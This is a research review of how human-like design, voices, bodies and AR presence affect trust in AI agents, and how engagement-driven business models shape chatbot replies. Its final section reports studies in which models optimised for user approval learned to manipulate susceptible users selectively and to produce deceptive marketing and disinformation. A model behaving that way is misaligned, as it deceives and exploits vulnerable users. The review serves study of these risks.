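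Such contrasts provide too little evidence for Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' conclusion that governance of human-like AI should take account of culture. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to detect effects of 0.4 standard deviations or more. The redesign's overall effect on human-likeness was smaller than that. Six countries, three redesigned versions and six survey questions on engagement and trust also make 108 possible comparisons with the least human-like version. If the redesign had no effect, about five of them would still reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance.

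The Japanese result also concerns one particular version of the chatbot, so it is not simply the opposite of the Brazilian result. An informal chatbot that shows no warmth may just seem rude, especially in a language whose grammar marks politeness.

*Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis, found that the link between anthropomorphism and trust was stronger in Eastern cultures and weaker in more individualistic ones. The Japanese result was in the opposite direction. In the first experiment, Japan and South Korea resembled Germany and the United States more than they resembled India or Indonesia. Dividing countries into East and West seems too crude, and larger samples within each country are needed to work out what should replace that division.

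### Studies that find more trust

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that people trust a friendlier chatbot more. Their 115 participants, mostly of student age, talked with versions of Gemini 2.0. Half of them each tried nine versions, which combined low, medium or high warmth with low, medium or high competence. The other half each tried nine versions that varied in the same way in cognitive empathy (recognising what the user feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling).

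| Change from low to high | Perceived human-likeness (7-point scale) | Stated trust (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Competence | No clear effect | +2.3 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Affective empathy | +0.5 | No clear effect |

The qualities that make a chatbot seem human overlap only partly with those that make people trust it. People found the chatbot more human when they discussed relationships or lifestyle than when they discussed biology or history, but they did not trust it more.

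Raising warmth from low to medium produced almost all of the benefit, and going from medium to high produced no clear gain in human-likeness or trust. This could explain much of the disagreement with the ten-country experiment, because an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot may already be about as warm as Kadambi's medium version. Her method also tends to produce larger effects, because each participant met nine chatbots in one sitting. They could compare a cold one directly with a friendly one and may have guessed what the researchers were varying. Participants in the ten-country experiment met only one chatbot.

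The evidence from adjustable chatbots is weaker. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project with a GPT-4.1 chatbot whose personality they could adjust using eight sliders. Average trust rose from 3.57 before the chats to 3.85 afterwards, but participants first rated automated agents in general and then rated this chatbot. No group used a version with a fixed personality, so the increase could reflect an hour with any competent chatbot. A quarter of the participants said that moving the sliders made little difference.

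Meta-analyses tend to be more favourable to human-like design. *A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey* pooled 82 samples from 42 articles and found positive effects on customers' responses, though not on their negative attitudes. But pooling studies doesn't remove their flaws. If researchers ask the same users how human a chatbot seems and how much they trust it, people who enjoyed the chat may rate it highly on both.

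In the ten-country data, people who rated the chatbot as more human also trusted it more, but making the chatbot more human did not raise average trust, so the correlation alone can mislead. The systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found a similar split. Experiments that varied human-like features gave mixed results, several of them null, but in a study of people who already used a virtual assistant, those who saw it as more human trusted its integrity more.

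There may also be less trust to gain than the theory assumes. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people saw artificial agents as less competent and less likeable than human partners but trusted them about as much. If people already trust an agent as much as they trust a person, making it more human-like may not increase that trust.

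### Trust, reliance and competence

How much people say they trust an agent can differ from how much they act on what it says. Colombatto and colleagues measured both. Participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT, and could then change their own. People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to take its advice (−0.10). People who thought it more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more emotion took it slightly less often. These are correlations, so they can't show that changing someone's view of ChatGPT would change what they do.

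*Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how an agent's manner affects people's reliance on it. In a trivia game, participants saw only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I believe it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They gained points for relying on a correct answer and lost points for relying on a wrong one. Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised the agent's perceived warmth by 33% but reliance by only 1.68%. Perceived competence rose by 8%, and it predicted reliance better than warmth or human-likeness did. Zhou and colleagues call the influence of greetings on these perceptions "consequential", which is fair for warmth, but greetings had little effect on reliance.

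Perceived competence explains more of the pattern than the difference between what people report and what they do. That difference can't explain the ten-country experiment, where the redesign changed neither perceived competence nor stated trust. The greetings slightly raised both perceived competence and reliance. In Kadambi's experiment, high warmth raised perceived competence by 0.4 points and trust by 0.6, while making the chatbot more capable raised perceived competence by almost three points and trust by 2.3.

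A friendly manner may therefore earn trust mainly when users take it as a sign of ability. This hypothesis comes from three experiments with different measures, and a proper test would need to vary friendliness while holding perceived ability constant. Research on robots offers some support, as *Humans vs. Robots* found that perceived intelligence and likability explained trust better than human-likeness did.

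### Higher stakes, longer use and undisclosed AI

*Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* cites experiments in which empathic replies made medical chatbots seem warmer, which in turn increased trust and the intention to use them. Empathy that seemed fake worked less well. These results may depend on the stakes, since people have more to lose when they ask a chatbot about chest pain than about recipes. They may also depend on what was measured, because intending to use a medical chatbot is not the same as following its advice.

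A single round of a trust game also can't show how people react to mistakes. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites evidence that human-like agents lose less of users' trust when they make errors. If this is true of current chatbots, human-like design could be risky even if it leaves initial trust unchanged, because users would be slower to give up on an unreliable agent.

Different kinds of trust may also grow at different speeds. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* cites earlier research suggesting that friend-like chatbots gain emotional trust quickly, while formal, task-oriented ones are more likely to gain behavioural trust over time by performing well. A five-minute chat would show only the start of either process.

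Participants in all the experiments above on human-like design and advice-taking were told they were dealing with an AI. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that people felt closer to AI than to human partners only when the AI was labelled as human. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), an experiment modelled on romance scams, people trusted a language model more than human operators who followed the same instructions, and 46% of the model's targets complied, significantly more than with the humans. Neither experiment compares a more human-like AI with a less human-like one, but both give reason not to apply the ten-country result to agents that don't disclose that they are AI.

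That result comes from text chats, and a voice may be a stronger cue. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and current models are far more capable. If trust follows perceived competence, people probably trust today's chatbots more than they trusted GPT-4o, regardless of tone.

### From trust to harm

Human-like design does not always make people trust text chatbots more. More trust is also not harmful in itself, because a person who ignores a correct answer can lose as much as one who accepts a wrong answer. The harm comes from relying on an agent much more or much less than its accuracy justifies.

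Participants in Colombatto's study relied too much on advice labelled as ChatGPT's, without any human-like design to encourage them. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as people's own first guesses (62.7%). When the two conflicted, people switched to the advice 58% of the time, and their final accuracy was 63.1%. They had read a short introduction that mentioned ChatGPT's articulate responses and 100 million users, but the advice itself was only a line of text with ChatGPT's name on it. Removing names, emojis and friendly greetings from chatbots would do little to reduce this kind of over-reliance.

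Human-like design could also harm people who do not trust the agent's information. A user may doubt a companion's facts and still lose sleep talking to it, or feel guilty about leaving it. In Colombatto's sample, more frequent users of companion apps rated ChatGPT as more conscious but took less of its advice. This is only a hint, because participants rated and received advice from ChatGPT, not their own companions. But a safety test that checked only whether users trust a chatbot's information too much could pass a product that people find very hard to stop using.

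## What changes when the agent has a voice, a face or a body in the room?

In the ten-country experiment, the chatbot's only face was an emoji. Other agents speak aloud, and some have an animated body or seem to stand in the user's living room. They can use the signals people use with each other, such as tone of voice, eye contact, gestures and position. These signals often make an agent seem more present, but they don't always make people like or trust it more. Most experiments with these agents were small and took place in laboratories, often with bulky headsets.

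### Voice and sound

Pitch, pace and pauses carry clues about mood that plain text leaves out, so an expressive voice might make an agent seem more alive and more trustworthy. Reinders, Butler and Marriott (2025), in *It Brought the Model to Life*, tested a version of this idea by giving talking 3D-printed models of the Egyptian pyramids and the Saturn V rocket to 12 people who were blind or had low vision. In one mode, a model greeted the user, made small talk, spoke about itself in the first person in a characterful voice, and vibrated in the user's hand. In the other, its manner was plainer and the speech came from a separate loudspeaker. Participants found the first mode livelier and more engaging, but the results for trust were inconclusive.

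The two modes differed in five ways, so the voice may not explain the result. Adding a voice made no difference to politeness in Reeves and Nass's experiments. To isolate the effect of vocal expression, researchers would have to compare a flat voice with a lively one speaking the same words. A four-week trial came closer by comparing a neutral voice with an engaging one, though it focused mainly on loneliness and dependence.

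A voice can also seem to come from a particular place. A sound on someone's left reaches their left ear slightly earlier and louder than their right. Software can imitate these differences in headphones, and if it also tracks the listener's head, the voice seems to stay in the same place when they turn. Cheng, Bloch and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* to give an agent a body that people could hear but not see.

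The 24 participants each had four three-minute conversations with an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on topics such as a recent holiday. In two of the conversations, the agent's voice moved around the room. In one of those and one of the other two, participants also heard the agent's footsteps and the sounds of it typing, pouring water or stapling papers.

Both the moving voice and the added sounds increased co-presence, the feeling of sharing a place with the agent. People also turned their heads 12% more when the voice moved, and four said they had turned to look towards it. With the added sounds, however, people felt that they and the agent gave each other less attention and understood each other less well. They also liked the agent less, and their conversations were about 20 words shorter, compared with a study average of 404 words.

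The agent may have seemed not to be listening, like a colleague who staples papers while you talk, or the noise may have made the speech harder to follow. Comparing the effect with that of meaningless noise, such as a dishwasher's, would help separate the two explanations. The gain in co-presence may be larger than it would be elsewhere, because participants had first walked around the room and handled objects like those the agent would seem to use.

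### Eyes and faces

Eye contact shows people that they have someone's attention, and they react to it even when the eyes are virtual. *Does a Digital Assistant Need a Body?* (Kim, Boelling and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier experiments in which people respected the personal space of virtual characters that held eye contact, and said those characters influenced them more. In another of these experiments, people remembered more of a robot's story when the robot looked at them more.

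Looking away at the right moments works better than constant staring, though. *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026) cites an experiment on virtual agents that did this during pauses. They seemed to be thinking, and users disclosed more to them than to agents that stared continuously or looked away at the wrong time.

Kim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which adding a face to a voice or text interface affected people more than making the face more realistic did. A face adds expression as well as gaze. *Exploring Virtual Agents for Augmented Reality* (Wang, Smith and Ruiz, 2019) describes research in which people trusted emotionally expressive agents more, but only when the emotion matched what the agent was saying. A face could therefore reduce trust in a companion that smiles while discussing bad news.

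### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed a hypothetical curve relating people's affinity for a robot to how human-like it is. Affinity rises at first, drops sharply when the robot looks almost human (the "uncanny valley"), and recovers once the robot is nearly impossible to tell from a person.

The uncanny valley is hard to test for, because one creepy face doesn't show that a valley exists. A researcher needs a range of agents from artificial to human (at least five by one standard and three by another) and independent ratings of how human each one looks. To support the idea, eeriness ratings have to peak among the almost-human agents. Mori used zombies and corpses as examples, but they are poor test cases because they may disturb people by reminding them of death.

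Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, reviewed 53 studies of eeriness and trust. Many reported that eeriness reduced trust, while others found no effect. Several did not produce an uncanny valley, so they could not test its effect on trust.

Most of the 53 studies used still images or imagined scenarios, and most measured trust by asking people about it. Still images and imagined scenarios leave out timing errors, such as a mistimed blink or a three-second delay before an answer, so these studies may miss much of what makes a talking character eerie. They also can't show whether the feeling wears off after a week of conversation. The review supports the modest claim that an eerie agent can lose people's trust, but it doesn't identify a safe level of realism for designers to aim for.

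Realism can also reduce social presence. Arora and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Nowak and Biocca in which people reported more social presence with a less human-like image than with a highly human-like one. The proposed explanation is that a realistic face raises expectations that the character's behaviour doesn't meet. Today's language models converse far better than the characters of 2003, so a character with a realistic face is now more likely to meet those expectations. Stiff movements and long pauses could still reduce social presence.

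### Gestures

Pauses matter because people take turns quickly. The average gap between speakers in spoken English is about 239 milliseconds. The agent that Arora and colleagues built took about two seconds to reply, so they tested ways of filling the wait. Eighteen people wearing virtual reality headsets chatted in a virtual café with Alex, a character playing their childhood friend. While the software prepared a reply, Alex either did nothing, said something like "hmm", had a loading spinner over his head, or made a thinking gesture such as tapping his fingers.

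The gestures made Alex seem more lifelike and socially present than the spinner did, and the spinner made him seem less human. Of these signals, only the spinner accurately showed what was happening, because the gestures suggested a person thinking when there was none. Arora and her co-authors acknowledge a trade-off between transparency and presence. For a companion app, the more engaging option is also the more misleading one.

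*Influence of Personality and Communication Behavior of a Conversational Agent* (Koleva, Vergari et al., 2024) tested gestures in augmented reality. Thirty students asked a virtual assistant for things to do in their city. Each student met both Sammy, a cheerful blue mouse who made jokes, and Olive, a serious, green, human-like figure. Each character appeared once with friendly and once with annoyed body language, and the recommendations were the same.

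| Average rating | Friendly gestures | Annoyed gestures | Sammy | Olive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 5.83 | 4.94 | 5.73 | 5.03 |
| Dependability | 5.50 | 4.92 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Politeness and trustworthiness of responses | 5.12 | 4.45 | 5.11 | 4.45 |
| Understanding each other's messages | 3.46 | 3.26 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Co-presence | No clear difference | No clear difference | 4.21 | 4.04 |

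The assistant's body language changed how dependable it seemed, though it had no bearing on the quality of the recommendations. But there was no neutral version, so the difference may be due more to rudeness making the assistant seem less dependable than to friendliness making it seem more so. In Kadambi's experiment with text chatbots, too, most of the benefit came from moving from low to medium warmth. Koleva and her co-authors also changed body language as a whole, so their results don't show the effect of a smile alone.

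Twenty-four of the 30 students preferred Sammy, and 70% named the annoyed Olive the least enjoyable version. Sammy's less human appearance may explain why he felt more present, as Koleva and her co-authors suggest, but Sammy and Olive also differed in voice and humour, and the difference in co-presence was small.

### An assistant that walks

Kim and colleagues asked whether a home assistant benefits from having a body. Fifteen people wore an AR headset and gave instructions to three assistants. The first was only a voice. The second had a woman's body but stood in one place and did everything on a virtual tablet. The third walked over to things and used her hands. To turn on a lamp, for example, she reached for the switch, and a connected bulb lit up.

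| Average rating | Voice only | Standing body | Walking body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence | 3.62 | 4.50 | 5.38 |
| Immersion and excitement | 3.61 | 4.50 | 4.82 |
| Reliability | 3.87 | 4.23 | 5.18 |
| Confidence that she could sense the surroundings | 4.27 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Confidence that she was no longer watching or listening | 2.67 | 3.27 | 5.07 |

The standing body clearly increased social presence, but the increases in trust and confidence were not statistically significant. Trust and confidence rose clearly only when the assistant walked. Each of the 15 participants met all three assistants, so the contrast between them was obvious, and the small sample makes the size of each difference uncertain.

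The extra confidence in the walking assistant was not justified, because a hidden operator chose the replies of all three assistants and the walking one was no more capable than the voice-only one. Most of the tasks after the lamp were pretend. When a participant asked the walking assistant to close the laboratory's main door, it went out, came back and reported that it had done so, but nobody had programmed anything to close the door.

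The last row of the table is the most worrying. When participants asked for privacy, the walking assistant left through the door, while the standing one put on headphones and closed her eyes. People were far more confident that the one who left could no longer see or hear them, but the operator was following the session on live video and audio. An animated exit doesn't show whether a microphone is on, yet it convinced people much more than a spoken promise did.

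Kim and colleagues doubt that a body would add much to users' confidence when they can see the result for themselves, as they can with a lamp. A body should matter most when users can't check the result, which is also when misplaced confidence does the most damage.

Walking makes an agent seem more present only if the agent doesn't pass through physical objects. In an earlier experiment, some people met a virtual character in a motorised wheelchair who asked them to open a door and move a chair out of the way. Others met a version that passed through both. The first version seemed more present and more intelligent.

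### Sharing a room with a virtual person

*Social interaction in augmented reality* (Miller, Jun and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people behave around a virtual person as they would around a real one. The study used Microsoft's HoloLens, a headset with see-through lenses that overlay virtual objects on the wearer's view of the room.

In one experiment, a virtual person walked across the room, sat on one of two chairs and talked about themselves for 41 seconds. The experimenter then asked the participant, who had watched through a headset, to take a seat. All 27 people who kept the headset on chose the empty chair, and 25 of them turned towards the virtual person as they sat down. Another 29 people took the headset off before sitting down, so both chairs looked empty, and 21 of them still avoided the one where the virtual person had been.

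The study did not compare the virtual person with an ordinary virtual object, so it can't show that people avoided the chair out of politeness. They might also avoid a chair with a stack of virtual books on it. Turning towards the virtual person also meant turning towards the middle of the room, which people may do anyway. The result without the headset is the most interesting, because it suggests that a virtual person can change how someone uses a real place after the display is off. It is also imprecise, because with 21 people out of 29, the true share could be anywhere from about 54% to 85%.

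Another experiment built on an old finding that people tend to do better on easy tasks and worse on hard ones when someone is watching. Participants had three minutes to solve ten anagrams, either alone or with a virtual person sitting nearby. In the first round, those with the virtual person solved more easy anagrams (8.8 against 6.8) and fewer hard ones (2.5 against 4.2) than those working alone, as they might with a human audience.

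Everyone then did three more rounds, so that each person tried both easy and hard anagrams, alone and with the virtual person, and the effect disappeared. In the later rounds, people solved slightly fewer easy anagrams with the virtual person than alone (7.2 against 8.0) and about as many hard ones. They may have got used to the character, who never spoke after the introduction. The first-round groups also had only 13 or 14 people each, so chance could have exaggerated the original effect.

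A 2021 follow-up gives some reason for doubt. For *Social Presence Outside the Augmented Reality Field of View*, Miller and Bailenson published their plan in advance and repeated the anagram task with the virtual person in view, out of view or absent. The virtual person felt less present when out of view, but they found no difference in task performance.

The follow-up also shows that a virtual person sitting beside the user vanishes when the user looks straight ahead. This happens because the original HoloLens can draw virtual objects only in a window about the size of a sheet of A4 paper at arm's length, while the wearer sees the real room almost all the way to each side. Later headsets have larger windows, so they may produce stronger effects than these experiments found.

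### What AR users fail to notice

A virtual character could draw a person's attention away from the real world by covering real things or by occupying the person so fully that they miss things in plain sight.

Miller and colleagues tested the first possibility with 51 pairs of strangers who talked for five minutes. One person in each pair wore a HoloLens, which showed a university logo either over their partner's face or beside their partner. They report that wearers felt less connected to their partners wherever the logo was, but their averages don't fit that summary well. When the logo covered the partner's face, wearers rated their closeness at 2.9 out of 7 and their partners rated it at 3.7. When the logo was beside the partner, wearers rated it at 3.7 and their partners at 3.5. This suggests that covering the face reduced closeness more than the headset did, although the difference between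 the two conditions narrowly missed statistical significance.

Inattentional blindness is the failure to see things in plain sight. In the best-known demonstration, people who are busy with a task fail to see someone in a gorilla suit. In *On the Go with AR*, Kim, Kumaran and colleagues (2025) used a virtual Godzilla 1.9 metres tall. They had 24 people walk through a hallway eight times wearing a HoloLens 2 headset, looking for glowing gems. Half the gems were real lamps and half were virtual copies. Some walks had little virtual content, while on others it covered about two-thirds of the wall surfaces. On half the walks, people also had to stay inside a moving virtual ring.

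Eight of the 24 participants never noticed Godzilla. Those who did were more likely to first see it on a walk with less virtual content, and only one person first saw it while following the ring. But Godzilla was also virtual and could appear only in the headset's small window. The experiment shows that busy people miss large virtual objects, but not that they would miss a real bicycle. Participants found more of the real gems than the virtual ones.

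The search task may determine what people notice. In earlier experiments, people who searched only for virtual targets later remembered the real objects around them less well than the virtual ones. This difference disappeared in the Godzilla experiment, where half the targets were real. If the task explains this, a virtual guide who talks about the buildings in a street might leave people more aware of the street than a companion who talks about their day at work.

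The kind of distraction also matters. Baek, Qu and Gorlatova (2025), in *AR-TMT*, had 34 people select 25 numbered discs in order while virtual distractions appeared among them. Symbols that resembled the numbers slowed people down, while colourful, flickering shapes mainly disrupted the start of the task. By analogy, an agent's movement might distract someone only briefly, but talk that resembles what they are thinking about might interfere for longer. However, the experiment did not include an agent, and even the targets were virtual.

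Wang and colleagues came closest to testing attention with an agent that talks. They had 24 people search for hidden objects in pictures on a real touchscreen while an AR assistant gave hints when asked. The assistant was a voice, a virtual smart speaker, a full-size man or a miniature man standing on the desk. They recorded where people looked and asked them how distracting each assistant was. Participants preferred the miniature man, partly because he was a novelty and the full-size one was more uncanny. But every round included an assistant, so the study can't show whether people notice less of the real world when an assistant is present.

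None of these experiments measured whether people miss real objects while an AR agent is talking to them. This is a serious gap, because people might use a talking companion while walking through traffic. An experiment could randomly assign people to a visible agent, a voice alone or no agent, and count how many real obstacles they miss on the same route. The agent's body might matter, since Cheng and colleagues cite research in which agents without a body had advantages for drivers, who already have to watch the road.

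### Companions at home

In *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) studied 17 people who already had close relationships with AI companions, unlike the laboratory participants who met a virtual stranger. Twelve described their companion as a close friend and five as a romantic partner. For three weeks, participants kept photo diaries of everyday situations in which they talked to their companion or imagined doing so. The researchers used generative AI to make pictures, based on these diaries, of how the companion might appear through mixed-reality glasses, and interviewed participants about the pictures.

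Participants expected a companion with a body to be more supportive but also more intrusive. A fixed appearance would make the companion more concrete but leave less to the imagination, so some users could lose part of what they value in a text companion. Participants also wanted the companion to develop without turning into someone else.

A body would also raise social questions, because other people could notice a relationship that had been private on a phone. Chen and her co-authors call the move to a body "relational escalation" and list stronger emotional dependence and more sensitive disclosures among its risks. They also warn that users might rely too much on a companion's guidance about their surroundings, for example by following it somewhere unsafe.

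No one in the study wore the glasses. The study records what committed users hope for and fear, and people often predict their own reactions badly. It can't show that a body makes users more dependent. That would take a trial in which the same companion has a body for some users but not for others.

### What applies to current products

Ani is an animated companion in xAI's chatbot Grok. One participant in Chen's study used Ani for 30 to 60 minutes a day and described the relationship as romantic. Koleva's findings on body language are the most relevant to a product like this, since friendly gestures can make an agent more appealing and make it seem more dependable without improving its answers. The findings on seats and walking probably don't apply, because a character on a screen doesn't take up space in the room.

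Replika's AR mode is a partial exception, since its avatar can seem to sit on the user's sofa, but only while the user holds up the phone. The seat experiment suggests the sofa might feel different afterwards, though the experiment used a headset and involved only one meeting.

Cheng and colleagues note that Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses have no display and rely mainly on sound, so the evidence on virtual clutter has little bearing on them. The evidence on spatial sound could apply quite directly, because Cheng's participants also heard the agent without blocking out the room. If the assistant's voice seemed to come from a particular place, wearers would probably feel more as though someone was with them. They might also turn their heads towards the voice, which could be dangerous on a busy street. A further concern is that wearable agents that can follow what their users look at could adjust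 their persuasion to each reaction.

Novelty makes all these predictions uncertain. Only two of Wang's 24 participants had used an AR headset before, and most of Arora's were new to virtual reality. The audience effect in Miller's anagram experiment had disappeared by the second three-minute round. An embodied agent that converses well might hold people's interest longer than a silent figure on a chair did, but none of these experiments followed people who used such an agent for weeks.

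## How does the commercial drive for engagement shape what an agent says?

Companies earn money from consumer conversational agents mainly through subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Of these, advertising revenue is most closely tied to the time people spend chatting. But a firm that sells no ads may still train its models on users' ratings or choose between versions by how many people come back, and either practice can change what the agent says.

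### What each business model rewards

Subscribers pay a flat fee however much they chat. Character.AI's paid plan, for example, costs $9.99 a month. Suppose an hour of chat costs the company 20 cents in computing. A subscriber who chats for ten hours a month leaves it $7.99, while one who chats for 60 hours costs it $12, more than she pays. The most profitable subscriber chats little and never cancels. The company can't simply discourage long chats, because heavy users may be the least likely to cancel, but it gains more from making people reluctant to cancel than from prolonging their conversations. Replika reserves "full memory" for subscribers, who would lose it by cancelling.

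Most users never subscribe. In research that Rijo cites, fewer than 5% of companion-app users do. Every message from the rest costs the company money, so a firm with a free plan needs them to upgrade eventually, buy something in the app or look at ads.

In-app purchases make money when a user wants something enough to buy it on the spot, so how badly users want to continue matters more than how long they have chatted. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes what happened when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, which then supplied Replika's language model, recalled distraught users writing on forums that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. If they did, some of the most vulnerable users were among those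 with the strongest reason to pay.

Advertisers in ChatGPT can pay for each view of an ad or for each click, according to OpenAI's help page on ads. When advertisers pay per view, OpenAI can earn more by having more conversations in which to place ads. Paying per click favours conversations in which the user is close to buying something, so a short conversation about which tent to buy can earn more than a long one about a divorce.

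### Advertising in ChatGPT and other chatbots

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, at first to adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost paid plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises no ads on the more expensive plans and says free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. In effect, free users get more computing if they accept ads.

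ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. By 31 August, it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, it covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's income. DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts the company's total 2025 revenue at $20 billion. Ads earn less than a dollar a year per user, averaged over ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, many of whom see no ads. One $79.99 Replika subscription brings in about as much as ads earn in a year from 80 or more weekly ChatGPT users.

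OpenAI also has more ad space than it can fill. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI turned to two advertising-software companies. While ad space goes unsold, an extra half-hour of chat adds little ad revenue, so OpenAI gains more by finding advertisers than by keeping people talking. That could change if demand from advertisers catches up.

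Ad revenue also depends on the topic. OpenAI said at launch that it would not place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. A user who spends an evening confiding in ChatGPT about her mental health therefore earns OpenAI little or no ad revenue that evening, but the habit may bring her back the next day to ask about a product, such as a tent.

OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply, while another turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads and uses a language model to nominate candidates. If the separation holds, advertisers can't pay to have ChatGPT praise their products in its answers.

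The separation does not stop OpenAI from training the model that writes the replies in ways that bring more people back. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust answers from a model trained to raise ad revenue, but it offers no evidence that OpenAI has trained one that way. According to PPC Land, OpenAI says it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Outsiders can't check this promise, and it covers only time spent. A company could ignore that measure and still choose whichever version of its model attracts the most daily users.

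In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it describes in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. Such a chat no longer separates the ad from the answer, so the user's protection depends on remembering who is paying for the agent.

Smaller companies can now run ads without building their own ad system. Rijo describes Kontext, which places ads inside conversations in other firms' apps, and Taboola, which opened its ad system to outside chatbot developers in June 2026. Character.AI started showing ads in its app in mid-2025. But the research firm EMARKETER expects more than 80% of US spending on AI advertising in 2026 to go to ads beside AI-generated content rather than inside chats.

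### How a business goal reaches a reply

The simplest way for the commercial drive for engagement to shape an agent's replies is through the preference training described earlier, with users in place of paid raters. ChatGPT users can give any reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI can adjust the model towards the replies they like. These ratings measure what people like at that moment, and they may feel differently after weeks of use.

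A company can also train a scoring model to predict whether the user will keep talking. It takes past conversations and marks each reply by whether the user wrote back. From these records, the scoring model learns to estimate $\hat{p}(x, y)$, the probability that a user will continue a conversation $x$ after receiving the reply $y$. When a new message arrives, the language model writes *N* possible replies and the software sends the one with the highest score:

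$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} \hat{p}(x, y)$$

The language model stays the same, but users see a different selection of its replies. Suppose 5% of its replies are clingy and the scoring model rates those highest. With eight candidates, the chance that at least one is clingy is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Users would then receive clingy replies almost seven times as often as they would without the scoring model.

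A small improvement in each reply can add up over a conversation. If every reply keeps the user with the same probability *p*, the chance that the chat reaches a second reply is *p*, the chance that it reaches a third is *p*², and so on. The expected number of replies is

$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - p}$$

Raising *p*, the chance that a user continues after each turn, from 0.6 to 0.7 lengthens the average chat from 2.5 turns to 3.3. The effect is larger when chats are already long. Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the average from 10 turns to 20. Real users don't leave at a constant rate, because they also stop for things like dinner and bedtime. The formula for the average, 1/(1 − *p*), also leaves out what the user gains.

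Ending each reply with an offer of more help is an easy way to raise *p*. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched six months of posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum for complaints about flattery and related behaviour. Some users thought that endings such as "Would you like me to..." were meant to maximise engagement. A helpful assistant would also offer to draft the email it had just recommended, so their suspicion isn't evidence of the company's motive.

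*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the companion app Chai tested the selection rule on groups of 10,000 new users. Choosing replies by predicted engagement lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. Under the formula above, a 70% longer conversation means the chance of leaving after each reply fell by about two-fifths, for example from 10% to 5.9%.

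Chai compared groups of users at the same time, so its results are good evidence that selection alone can keep people talking. Its language model was tiny by today's standards, so the effect may be a different size in current products. The results also don't show whether the extra conversation benefited users.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom gave more approval when manipulated. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that tested such a model on typical users would probably find nothing wrong. Using another language model to filter out bad replies during training helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became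 subtler.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou had language models compete for simulated audiences. When they trained the models on what the audience preferred, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In a social media task, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. Both tasks produced these results even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. The models wrote sales pitches and posts rather than holding conversations, and simulated audiences may reward exaggeration more than real ones do. Still, both experiments suggest that a company that trains a model to increase sales or engagement can make it manipulative without intending to.

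Companies can apply the same pressure to whole models. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares what they do. If it releases the version with the most return visits, it favours whatever traits brought people back, whether better answers or more flattery.

A developer can also use a persona prompt to make a character end every message with a question or say it missed the user. Character.AI users had created more than 18 million characters by May 2026, according to Rijo. If an app recommends the characters that receive the most messages, the ones that keep people chatting longest will reach the most newcomers, whatever their creators intended. The interface can add to the effect. Court documents from a Texas case, cited by Rijo, list Character.AI's typing indicators, its "um" and "uh", and its pauses that imitate a person composing a message.

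It is hard to tell how much the leading firms use these methods. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose assistants are optimised for engagement. They interviewed 18 people who used chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Many had started with work or study tasks and drifted into personal matters without noticing. But interviews with users can't establish how a company trained its model. Heavy use may also have another cause, since several participants couldn't find or afford a therapist.

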